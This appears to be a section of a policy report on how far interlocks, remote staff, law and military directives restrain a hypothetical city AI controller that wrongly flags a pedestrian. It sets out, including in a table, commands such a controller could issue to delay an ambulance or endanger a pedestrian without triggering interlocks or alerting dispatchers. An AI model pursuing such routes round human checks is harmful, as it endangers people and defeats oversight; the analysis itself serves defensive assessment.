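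Every company assured Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the senator's office, questions this, citing a case in Austin, Texas. In January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). There was no crash. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including some driven by humans.

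This case shows a gap in the companies' assurance. A car can reject advice that contradicts what it detects, but it asks for advice when it is unsure what it is detecting. An AI controller that took over the remote worker's job could mislead a car in the same way, even without being able to steer it.

The car's collision avoidance would then be the main protection for anyone in its path. It detects people and obstacles and brakes or swerves without waiting for remote staff, but it can't prevent every collision. The NTSB found that a Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A car braking hard from that speed needs about four metres to stop, so braking can't keep it from hitting someone who steps out closer than that.

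Collision avoidance is also a weaker barrier than a conflict monitor. Ghena and colleagues say a hardware fail-safe must reliably detect an unsafe command and be able to force a safe state instead. Traffic signals meet both requirements because engineers can list the unsafe combinations of lights in advance. Nobody can write such a list for a car, since 30 miles per hour is harmless on an empty road but deadly in a crowd. Software has to judge what is unsafe from moment to moment, and that software is part of the same driving system that might be at fault. Collision avoidance can protect people from a bad order by the city's AI controller, which only sends the taxis their destinations, but it can't be relied on against an error in the driving system itself.

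### When a fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation before crossing. Waymo said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But from about 5 p.m., requests arrived faster than staff could promptly answer them, and some cars waited at junctions.

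In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, at most 63, someone retrieved it. Waymo warned that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

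Because the cars shared the same remote staff, a small uncertainty in each car became a problem for the whole fleet. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. Suppose each worker takes 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 cars after ten minutes. The next car to ask will then wait more than four minutes. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask less often. Outsiders can't judge how much spare capacity the companies have, because all seven that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

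A more serious stoppage happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. More than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu halted, some in the middle lanes of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). A later commentary on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reported several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck for nearly two hours. It attributed the halt to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made each car stop where it was. Officials had not confirmed that explanation, but if it is right, a rule meant to keep a single car safe endangered people by stopping many cars at once.

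The fault stayed within Baidu. Two rival operators, Pony AI and WeRide, said their services in China were running normally, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. In the invented city, a single AI controller routes every taxi, so a fault in it could affect them all.

Ordinary events can also affect many cars together. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes how around a dozen Waymos got stuck after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of battery. In November, Waymo paused its service there when cars stalled on flooded streets. None of these systems had labelled anyone a threat, but the stoppages show that one fault or command can make many vehicles block other traffic.

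### Immobilised and hacked cars

Companies have been able to disable ordinary cars remotely for years. In 2010, Wired reported that a former employee of a car dealership in Texas had used its repossession system to disable more than 100 customers' cars. The system could prevent a car from starting but could not stop one that was already running, so owners were stranded but did not crash. A remote immobiliser without that limit would be far more dangerous.

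Security researchers have reached the controls of moving cars too. Ghena and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers broke into the internal network that links a car's electronic parts, both remotely and with physical access. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled the transmission of a Jeep while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Such flaws mean that a car's computer can't be relied on to block unauthorised commands.

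At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo executive Mauricio Peña said that nobody could hack into one of the company's cars and drive it remotely. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* pointed out that this leaves open whether an intruder could send a car false advice. The school bus incident in Austin gives this worry some support, since one wrong answer from a legitimate worker was enough to get the car past the bus.

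Software updates give a company more power over its cars than any remote driving tool does, because whoever controls the updates can change how a car drives as well as where it goes. In May 2026, after a robotaxi had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and issued new software, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026). If the city's AI controller could install software on the taxis, limits on remote commands would do little to restrain it. An assessor should therefore ask who can approve an update and whether the controller has access to that process.

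### Who can overrule the machine, and what the law requires

A police officer can take over a single robotaxi within minutes. When a Waymo got stuck near a shooting in Austin, an officer scanned a code on its side, reached the company's staff, got into the front seat and drove the car into a parking garage. This took under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). That is quick enough to clear a street but too slow to stop a car that is about to hit someone. It is also too slow for large numbers of cars, since at three minutes each, one officer would need more than 41 hours to move the 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout.

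Regulators act more slowly but can restrict a whole fleet. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to get past patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Less than a week later, the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways until the company corrects the problem (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets. After the Wuhan stoppage, China froze new licences, according to unnamed sources quoted in The Straits Times. By late July it had authorised robotaxis again (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, 2026).

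Rules made in advance are still incomplete. Markey's office found that the United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. A draft Chinese national standard would instead require the on-board system to cope by itself when its connection or remote help fails. That would address the reported cause in Wuhan more directly, because extra staff can't help a car that can't connect to them.

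The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its makers intend it as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, and design the system so that a person can oversee and interrupt it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. The Act largely leaves the requirements for cars to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval.

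Much will depend on what counts as a safety component, which the Act defines as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A supplier could argue that software that only adjusts how long lights stay green doesn't meet this definition, since the conflict monitor catches dangerous combinations of signals. But badly timed lights can delay an ambulance without ever showing a forbidden combination, which weakens that argument.

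### One pedestrian and one ambulance

Suppose the invented city's controller has wrongly flagged a pedestrian, Joan Pryce, as an armed robber. Elsewhere, an ambulance is taking a patient to hospital. The signals have conflict monitors like those in Michigan, and the taxis accept destinations and requests to stop but drive themselves. The table lists what the controller could try.

| Command | Likely result | Does an interlock block it? |
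|---|---|---|
| Give cars a green that conflicts with Pryce's walk signal | Lights go to flashing red | Yes, if the monitor's board forbids that combination |
| Cut her walk signal short | Traffic may start while she is still crossing | Not reliably: the Michigan monitor checked yellows and reds, and let short greens through |
| Send a taxi along the street she is crossing | The taxi brakes for her | No, but collision avoidance will usually prevent an injury |
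| Hold her at every crossing, or refuse her a taxi | Delay, denial of service | No |
| Take her to the wrong address once she is in a taxi | Misrouting | No, though she may be able to get out |
| Give cross traffic a green that conflicts with the ambulance's | Lights go to flashing red | Yes |
| Turn the lights red along the ambulance's route | Queues build up in front of it | No, though the crew may drive through red lights |
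| Stop taxis in the ambulance's lane | The ambulance has to wait or turn back | No: someone has to move the taxis |
| Send the crew a slow route | Misrouting, unless they know a better one | No |

The table has no command that would make a taxi run Pryce over. To do that, the controller would have to control the driving directly, change the taxi's software or exploit a flaw in its defences, and the city has given it control only over routing. Giving her a short walk signal is the most dangerous thing it could do to her with the permissions it has, and even that would hurt her only if a driver failed to see her.

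The ambulance is more exposed, because delay alone can kill its patient. In Hangzhou's test, a cleared route saved about 15 minutes. If the invented city's controller cleared the way for every ambulance except one, the patient in that ambulance could lose a similar amount of time while every signal worked correctly. Dispatchers might see only a slow journey, and they would have to compare it with many others to suspect the controller. To target a particular patient, the controller would also have to know who was in the ambulance, which a traffic system has no need to record.

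## Who may authorise force by police robots and drones

If the invented city fitted its police drones with electric-shock darts, the controller that wrongly flagged Joan Pryce as an armed robber could send one of them after her, and her safety would depend on whether anyone had given it permission to fire. The rules on when police may use force bind officers whatever tool they use, but they were written long before police robots, with an armed officer at the scene in mind.

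### The peacetime standard

The best-known international rules are the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement* (1990). They aren't a treaty, but the UN calls on governments to respect them in national law. Officers must try non-violent means first. They may fire at a person only when less extreme means are insufficient, and only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who poses such a danger or stop them escaping. They may shoot to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. They must give a clear warning and time to heed it, unless that would endanger someone or be pointless.

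Lawyers usually reduce these rules to three tests. Necessity means nothing milder would work. Proportionality means the force must fit the seriousness of the offence and the aim. Imminence means the harm is about to happen, so a past crime is not enough.

All three depend on facts that can change within seconds. A man who points a rifle at a crowd may be a lawful target, but once he drops it and raises his hands, he is not. A flag in a database doesn't change when he surrenders. Even if Pryce really had robbed a bank last month and the flag were accurate, shooting her as she crossed the road would still be unlawful, because she would be no danger to anyone.

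Using a remote machine removes one common reason for police to shoot, which is to save the officer's own life. A drone's operator isn't in danger, so she has to show that someone else was. A drone can also wait, move closer or risk being shot. Under a strict necessity test, force by a remote machine should therefore be harder to justify than force by an officer in the same situation.

American courts apply a looser test. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that force is lawful if it is objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. Courts don't generally require officers to choose the mildest means that would work. It's unclear how this test applies to a pilot a thousand miles away who knows only what the drone's camera and microphone pick up.

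A city council might try to decide in advance when drones may use force, as in the invented ordinance that lets them fire at anyone aiming a gun at a crowd. Its supporters could say that all police rules are general and that frightened officers apply them badly. But an officer can also notice things the rule doesn't list, such as a film crew, or an off-duty colleague aiming at the real gunman. Human Rights Watch argues that nobody could program or train a weapon for every situation of this kind.

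Courts have dealt with a much simpler version of the problem. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun in their empty farmhouse to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door, and it badly injured a man who had come to steal old bottles. The state's supreme court upheld damages against the couple because people may not use a device to do what they would have no right to do in person. The case concerned private property, but the same rule applies to the ordinance. That rule would allow an automatic weapon that fired only when a person on the spot could lawfully fire. The council would therefore have to prove that its drones can distinguish a killer from a thief, which the shotgun could not do.

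### Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at a protest march in Dallas, Texas, then took cover in a college building. Negotiators talked to him for about two hours. He told them he wanted to kill more officers and had planted bombs. Police Chief David Brown asked his team for a way to end the siege without losing anyone else, and approved their plan to put about a pound of explosive on a bomb-disposal robot. Officers steered it close to Johnson by remote control and detonated the charge, killing him. This was probably the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot.

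People made every decision in Dallas. Officers knew who Johnson was because he had been shooting at them, the chief gave permission, and officers drove the robot and set off the explosive. The case is evidence that police will kill with a remote-controlled machine, but not about whether software can choose whom to kill.

People argued afterwards about whether the force was necessary. Johnson was armed and had said he would kill again, and anyone who tried to arrest him would have walked into his line of fire. But he was cornered and had no hostages, and critics asked why the police could not have waited or used gas. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

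The robot was not a weapon until that night, so a police force that truthfully says it owns no armed robots may be able to make one in a few hours.

San Francisco tried to settle in advance whether its police could use robots for force. A 2021 California law, AB 481, requires police to get their local elected body's approval, at a public meeting, for a policy on military equipment, which includes remotely controlled ground and air vehicles. When the city's police submitted their policy in 2022, a member of the Board of Supervisors (the city's legislature) added a sentence forbidding the use of robots for force against anyone. The police replaced it with one allowing deadly force by robot when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other option. They said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might send one in with an explosive charge.

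On 29 November 2022 the supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three, on the condition that only a few of the most senior officers could authorise such force. A week later, after protests, they voted to bar lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

Even the approved version gave software no authority to decide, because an officer would have steered the robot and a senior officer would have approved the killing. That arrangement suits a siege, where there is time to telephone a chief, but not a shooting that lasts two minutes. A police force that wanted robots for such shootings would have a reason to let lower-ranking officers give permission. The supervisors withdrew their approval in seven days without altering any machine, and a later board could restore it just as fast.

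Some American states limit weapons on drones by law, and a police chief can't waive those limits. North Dakota's 2015 law bars police from arming drones with lethal weapons. An earlier draft would have banned less-lethal weapons too, but legislators removed that ban. Virginia forbids public agencies to deploy weaponised drones almost anywhere in the state. In 2023, Illinois banned lethal and less-lethal weapons, including chemical irritants, on police drones. Such laws may not apply to ground robots, like the one in Dallas, or to private companies.

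### Drones that answer an alarm

Many police forces now fly camera drones to emergencies, a practice called "drone as first responder" that Chula Vista, California, began in 2018. New York announced a programme in 2024 in which drones fly from police-station roofs to emergency calls and to alerts from microphones that detect gunfire. In the most automated systems, the alert itself launches the drone, and software flies it to the address while a pilot watches.

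The alert labels a place rather than a person, and the drone can only film. Any force comes from officers on the ground, who decide whether to use it. A false alert can still put someone at risk, because the officers arrive expecting a gunman. But arming these drones would be a larger change, because software already chooses where to send them.

Drones that can hurt people are now in American schools. The Texas company Mithril Defense installed its first system at Deltona High School in Florida, and at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado are due to have one this school year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*. Deltona High has about 40 drones in boxes around the auditorium, cafeteria, gym and some classrooms, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones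 on campus*.

A teacher starts the response with a phone app or panic button. Pilots in Austin then fly the drones through the corridors using three-dimensional maps and try to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. The pilots can use the drones to sound sirens, flash strobe lights and spray pepper gel. Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, told CBS News in *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* that, as a last resort, the pilots can ram the attacker with a drone at 60 miles per hour.

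If a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, the drone's operators can speak through its radio and try to persuade the child to put the gun down. If someone is already shooting, they immediately use pepper gel or ram the shooter with the drone, a company director said in EdexLive's *Drones to fight school shooters?*. His colleague Bill King said that AI does not operate the drones and that people find this reassuring.

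A person therefore triggers the force, but that person may not be a police officer. According to *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026), the company asks the police for permission to use force but will not wait for it in an emergency. Since the drones are meant for emergencies, a company employee in another state will often make the decision. The UN principles cover officials who exercise police powers, and it isn't obvious that they cover such an employee.

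In 2014 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked who is responsible if things go wrong when officers are less personally involved in using force. His report to the General Assembly also warned that officials might rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to check whether the force was excessive, according to Common Dreams (2014). Ramming is a good example. The drone weighs about two pounds, according to EdexLive, so at 60 miles per hour it would hit with about 330 joules, nearly three times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90 miles per hour. The attacker it hits may be a child.

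The company could also come to use its drones in more situations. Marston said they would not break up a schoolyard fight but could be used if a student pulled a knife. That may well meet the test of imminent danger, but the pilot would have to tell whether the student was threatening someone or only showing off the knife.

No pilot has yet used the system in a real shooting, so its speed and effect are known only from simulations and the company's claims. If the 15-second figure holds, it weakens the common argument for autonomous force that people are too slow. Marston says most school shootings end within two or three minutes, and he still expects a drone flown by a human pilot a thousand miles away to arrive in time. A few pilots might serve many schools, because attacks are rare and seldom coincide. But a wave of hoax alarms could overwhelm them, as the blackout in San Francisco overwhelmed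 Waymo's remote staff, and the company would then have a motive to let software fly the drones.

| Case | What starts it | Who directs the machine | Who triggers the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2016 | A siege after a shooting | Police operator | Police, with the chief's approval |
| San Francisco's withdrawn policy, 2022 | An imminent threat to life | Police operator | Police, with a senior officer's approval |
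| Camera drones | An emergency call or sensor alert | Software or a pilot | Officers on the ground, if anyone |
| School drones, 2026 | A staff alarm | Company pilot | Company pilot, with police permission if there is time |

### What the EU's AI Act restricts

In the European Union, the invented city's controller could break the law long before it used force. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that predict, based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's part in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. A controller that used all 10 million residents' journeys and contacts to score how dangerous they were would almost certainly be illegal. However, a police force might claim that one old arrest record takes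 its system outside the ban, because the prediction would no longer be based "solely" on profiling or personality.

The Act also bans live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it beforehand. In an urgent case, police can start before getting approval, but must apply for it within 24 hours.

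Armed robbery is on the list, so police could lawfully search for the robber whom the controller confuses with Pryce. A further rule protects her by forbidding anyone to take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely because of the system's output. Another provision requires at least two competent people to confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it. But countries can drop this requirement for policing if they consider it disproportionate, and it is one of the postponed high-risk duties. The second check also adds little if both people look at the same poor photograph, or if the second person knows that the first has agreed.

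These rules govern how police find and label people, while each country's police law and human rights law still determine who may order force. The Act also exempts AI that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, but it would apply if police borrowed a military system for ordinary law enforcement. A government that treated protest as a national-security matter would try to claim this exemption, and a court might have to decide whether it applied.

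### Soldiers who refuse to fire

Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, is more worried about machines that obey orders than about machines that hurt someone their owners never meant to hurt. In an essay for the Guardian in October 2026, which Formosa Deportiva republished, he recalled the 2011 uprising in Cairo's Tahrir Square. Roth argues that President Hosni Mubarak's fall became certain when the Egyptian army made clear that it would not fire on the protesters. Autonomous weapons would have fired if ordered to, and with them Mubarak might have stayed in power.

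The UN principles support his view that refusal matters. Governments may not punish officers who, in compliance with the principles, refuse an order to use force. Officers also cannot plead superior orders if they knew that an order which led to death or serious injury was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse it. Both rules depend on the order passing through someone who can refuse it. With an autonomous weapon, the only such person may be whoever switches it on.

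Roth adds that governments are not even negotiating about this danger. In September 2026, 128 states met to approve a report that could become the basis for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The report covers war but not repression, and Roth blames American and Russian lawyers for the omission. A simpler explanation for part of the omission is that the talks take place under a treaty on weapons of war.

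Some rules already exist. In 2019, members of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, discussed autonomous weapons that could deliver lethal or less-lethal force. They agreed that such weapons were not yet available but that the committee's guidance on peaceful assembly must prohibit them at assemblies, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019). The final text (United Nations, 2020) keeps a ban but describes the forbidden systems as ones that can use lethal force without meaningful human intervention. That wording might not cover a drone that sprayed a crowd with pepper gel by itself. The guidance also says that police must never use firearms to disperse an assembly, according to ICNL's summary, *General Comment No. 37*. These rules are unlikely to deter a ruler who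 is ready to shoot protesters, which is why Roth cares about the soldiers.

But soldiers are an unreliable check. Egypt's security forces killed hundreds of people during the 2011 uprising, even though the army held back. In August 2013, soldiers and police killed more than 800 while clearing a sit-in at Cairo's Rabaa al-Adawiya square. When a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the Tiananmen protesters in 1989, the leadership found other commanders. Refusal works only when enough people refuse at once, and rulers can choose units they trust.

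Another objection is that machines might be more restrained than frightened or vengeful people. Roth quotes an Israeli soldier who trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, because "the machine did it coldly". A drone doesn't panic when someone throws a bottle, and its makers could program it never to fire on an unarmed crowd. That would prevent some killings by nervous police, but it would not restrain the kind of ruler Roth is worried about, who controls the programming.

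Machines also need people to charge, load, repair and command them, and those people could refuse. But a ruler would need far fewer of them, perhaps a few dozen loyal technicians instead of thousands of soldiers, and none of them would have to look at the crowd. Roth's argument still holds in a more modest form, which is that autonomous weapons would let a government use force with the consent of many fewer people. His Egyptian example is hypothetical, and it belongs to the delegated route because it doesn't require an AI controller to go wrong.

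### Questions for a police force

An assessor who wants to know whether a police system could use force without a human decision should put these questions to the force, and ask for documents as well as assurances:

1. Who gives the last command before the machine uses force, and what can that person see and hear at that moment? A photograph and a threat score don't show whether someone has dropped a gun.
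2. Can the machine use force without that command, for example after it loses its connection? The force should be able to demonstrate the answer on the actual machine.
3. Which unarmed robots and drones could carry a weapon or an explosive, and who may attach one? The Dallas robot would have appeared on an inventory as bomb-disposal equipment.
4. Do the rules cover less-lethal devices, ramming and private contractors? If a contractor may act before the police reply, the contractor holds the decision authority.
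5. How old can a flag be when the police act on it, and who checks that the person is dangerous now?
6. Can an operator refuse an order without punishment, and how often has anyone done so? If operators have approved thousands of requests and refused none, the assessor should find out how long they spend on each.
7. Who can change any of these answers? A state law, a council vote, a chief's order and a software update offer very different degrees of protection, and the public may never hear about the last two.
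8. Who investigates after someone gets hurt? The UN principles call for independent authorities that can review the case, and they will need the machine's logs, the video and the name of whoever gave the command.

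## What military rules allow a weapon to decide

Police may shoot only at someone who is dangerous at that moment, but soldiers at war may attack an enemy soldier who is asleep or driving a supply lorry. The law of war permits attacks on people for belonging to the enemy's forces, so a military AI controller has to work out only whether a person is a lawful target, not whether he is about to hurt anyone. That is still hard, and the law holds people responsible for getting it right.

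### Who has to obey the law of war

The main rules are in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended them. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. If attackers doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The protocol doesn't specify how much doubt triggers this rule, so whoever sets the threshold on a weapon that scores people as possible targets is making a legal judgment as well as a technical one.

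Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law has no formula for comparing the two. Suppose a drone finds an ammunition lorry parked beside a clinic. Software might estimate how many people are inside the clinic. But the value of destroying the lorry depends on whether the enemy is about to run out of shells or has 50 more lorries, and the drone may have no information about that.

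Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes clear the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

The protocol makes "those who plan or decide upon an attack" responsible for the main precautions, and the Pentagon's law of war manual likewise treats these duties as binding on people rather than weapons. Commanders can be tried in court and can't hand their legal duties to a machine, but they may use a machine to carry out an attack if they can still meet those duties themselves. These treaties don't require a person to approve each shot.

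The hard question is how much a commander has to know when he launches a weapon. Suppose he sends one to circle over a valley for six hours and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. The valley has no civilians at first, but refugees arrive in the fourth hour with an old armoured ambulance. If the commander can't watch or recall the weapon, he can't stop it from attacking the ambulance. He could have reduced the risk by limiting the weapon to ten minutes or a smaller area.

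The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons generally know too little about what the weapons will do. They will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. This fits the weapon over the valley, but it fits a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles much less well, because the crew know roughly what it will hit and where. The argument therefore supports strict limits on area, time and type of target more strongly than it supports a ban on every autonomous weapon.

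### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Department of Defense has a detailed public policy on such weapons, the directive whose definitions this report uses. The department first issued it in 2012, and the current public text dates from January 2023. The directive applies only to the department's own weapons, and the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

The directive's central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It never defines "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained at the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level changes with the conditions in which a weapon operates. A commander who chooses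 the place, time and type of target has exercised some judgment, even if the weapon then selects individual targets without further human approval.

The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that work without one. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for approval, told reporters when the 2023 version came out that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

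It still requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it, and designers must give operators clear ways to switch its functions on and off. Weapons that use AI must also meet the department's ethical principles, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

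The department accepts that some mistakes will remain. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission, and it rules out the safest option, which would be never to fire. It doesn't give a number for those levels.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before the forces can use them. Three senior officials must agree each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also look at the test plans or results and the legal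 review.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only materiel (military equipment).
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft on deployment, again only against materiel.
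4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by stalling an engine with microwaves.

Because the exemption is restricted to materiel targets, a weapon designed to pick out and attack people by itself always needs the review, even if it is defending a base and an operator is watching. An exempt weapon can still kill people, because a crewed aircraft counts as materiel and a missile battery that fires at one can be exempt.

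| System | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless its operator halts it | Operator-supervised | No |
| The same gun, set to fire at swimmers | Operator-supervised | Yes, because people are not materiel |
| The same gun, with no way for an operator to halt it | Autonomous | Yes |
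| Drone that searches a valley for one model of tank | Autonomous | Yes |
| Software that ranks people for an officer to approve | Possibly not a weapon at all | No, if it isn't a weapon |

Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon outside these limits without the senior officials' approval. A weapon that has passed the review must be reviewed again if changes to its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets take it substantially beyond what the officials approved. A software update could therefore send a weapon back for review, but only if someone recognises that the change is substantial.

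The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality would still apply. But a waiver lets one official make a decision that normally requires three to agree, and the directive sets no time limit on waivers.

The directive doesn't require the department to announce its approvals either. Just Security reads the policy as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and notes that nobody has reported one in American service. But the directive doesn't forbid such weapons, and the department could keep an approval secret, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none has been approved.

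### The tanks that scatter

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of ten enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy them. By the time the drones arrive, 20 minutes after the sighting, the tanks have split up to seek cover. Just Security uses a case like this to examine whether the drones are then allowed to hunt for the tanks one by one.

The swarm was semi-autonomous at launch because an operator had selected a "specific target group". The directive defines this as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A semi-autonomous weapon may choose the order in which it attacks the group's members and when to fire at each.

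Once the tanks scatter, it is much harder to tell which ones the operator selected. After 20 minutes at 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where the aircraft saw it, an area of more than 300 square kilometres that may contain other tanks. A drone can check whether a tank matches its target profile, for example in shape and heat, but it can't check whether the tank was one of the ten unless something has tracked it since the sighting. If five similar tanks from another unit are nearby and the drones can't tell them from the original ten, about a third of the tanks they hit will be ones nobody selected.

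Those five might be lawful targets, but the software would have chosen to attack them. The directive is clearer on this than Just Security suggests. It states that a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group. Drones that search for any tank of the right model are therefore acting as autonomous weapons. If they cannot find the ten within the time and area their commander intended, they must stop or ask an operator. A swarm whose radio link the enemy has jammed could not ask, so it would have to stop.

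However, the definition depends on intent, because a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" the selected targets. Homing missiles that lock on after launch qualify if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The brigade could argue that it did the same by giving its drones a small search area. The directive sets no maximum area, no maximum time since the last sighting and no minimum probability that a tank the drones find is one of the ten.

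The swarm's classification affects who has to approve it. If the army classes it as semi-autonomous, it goes through the ordinary procurement process, but if the army accepts that it will search for targets, three senior officials must review it twice. Both the army and the manufacturer have a reason to prefer the semi-autonomous classification. Just Security adds that it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm broke the law of war after the tanks had scattered.

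Some weapons could already find and attack targets on their own, and only policy makes them semi-autonomous. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find and track targets by themselves, but an operator makes the final decision to attack. A new order could let such a weapon make that decision without any change to the machine.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the unpublished document and described it in a report that NDTV republished. The doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

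That would move humans from in the loop to on the loop, and possibly out of it entirely. These passages are in a chapter about the future, though, and don't approve any weapon. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This describes the present, so it doesn't contradict a forecast that AI will do so later. The official did not explain which decisions are critical. The statement is also hard to reconcile with air-defence weapons that choose which incoming missile to fire at, unless the department doesn't count their software as AI.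 The statement would be more useful if it named the systems it covered and promised that the same limits would apply to them in future.

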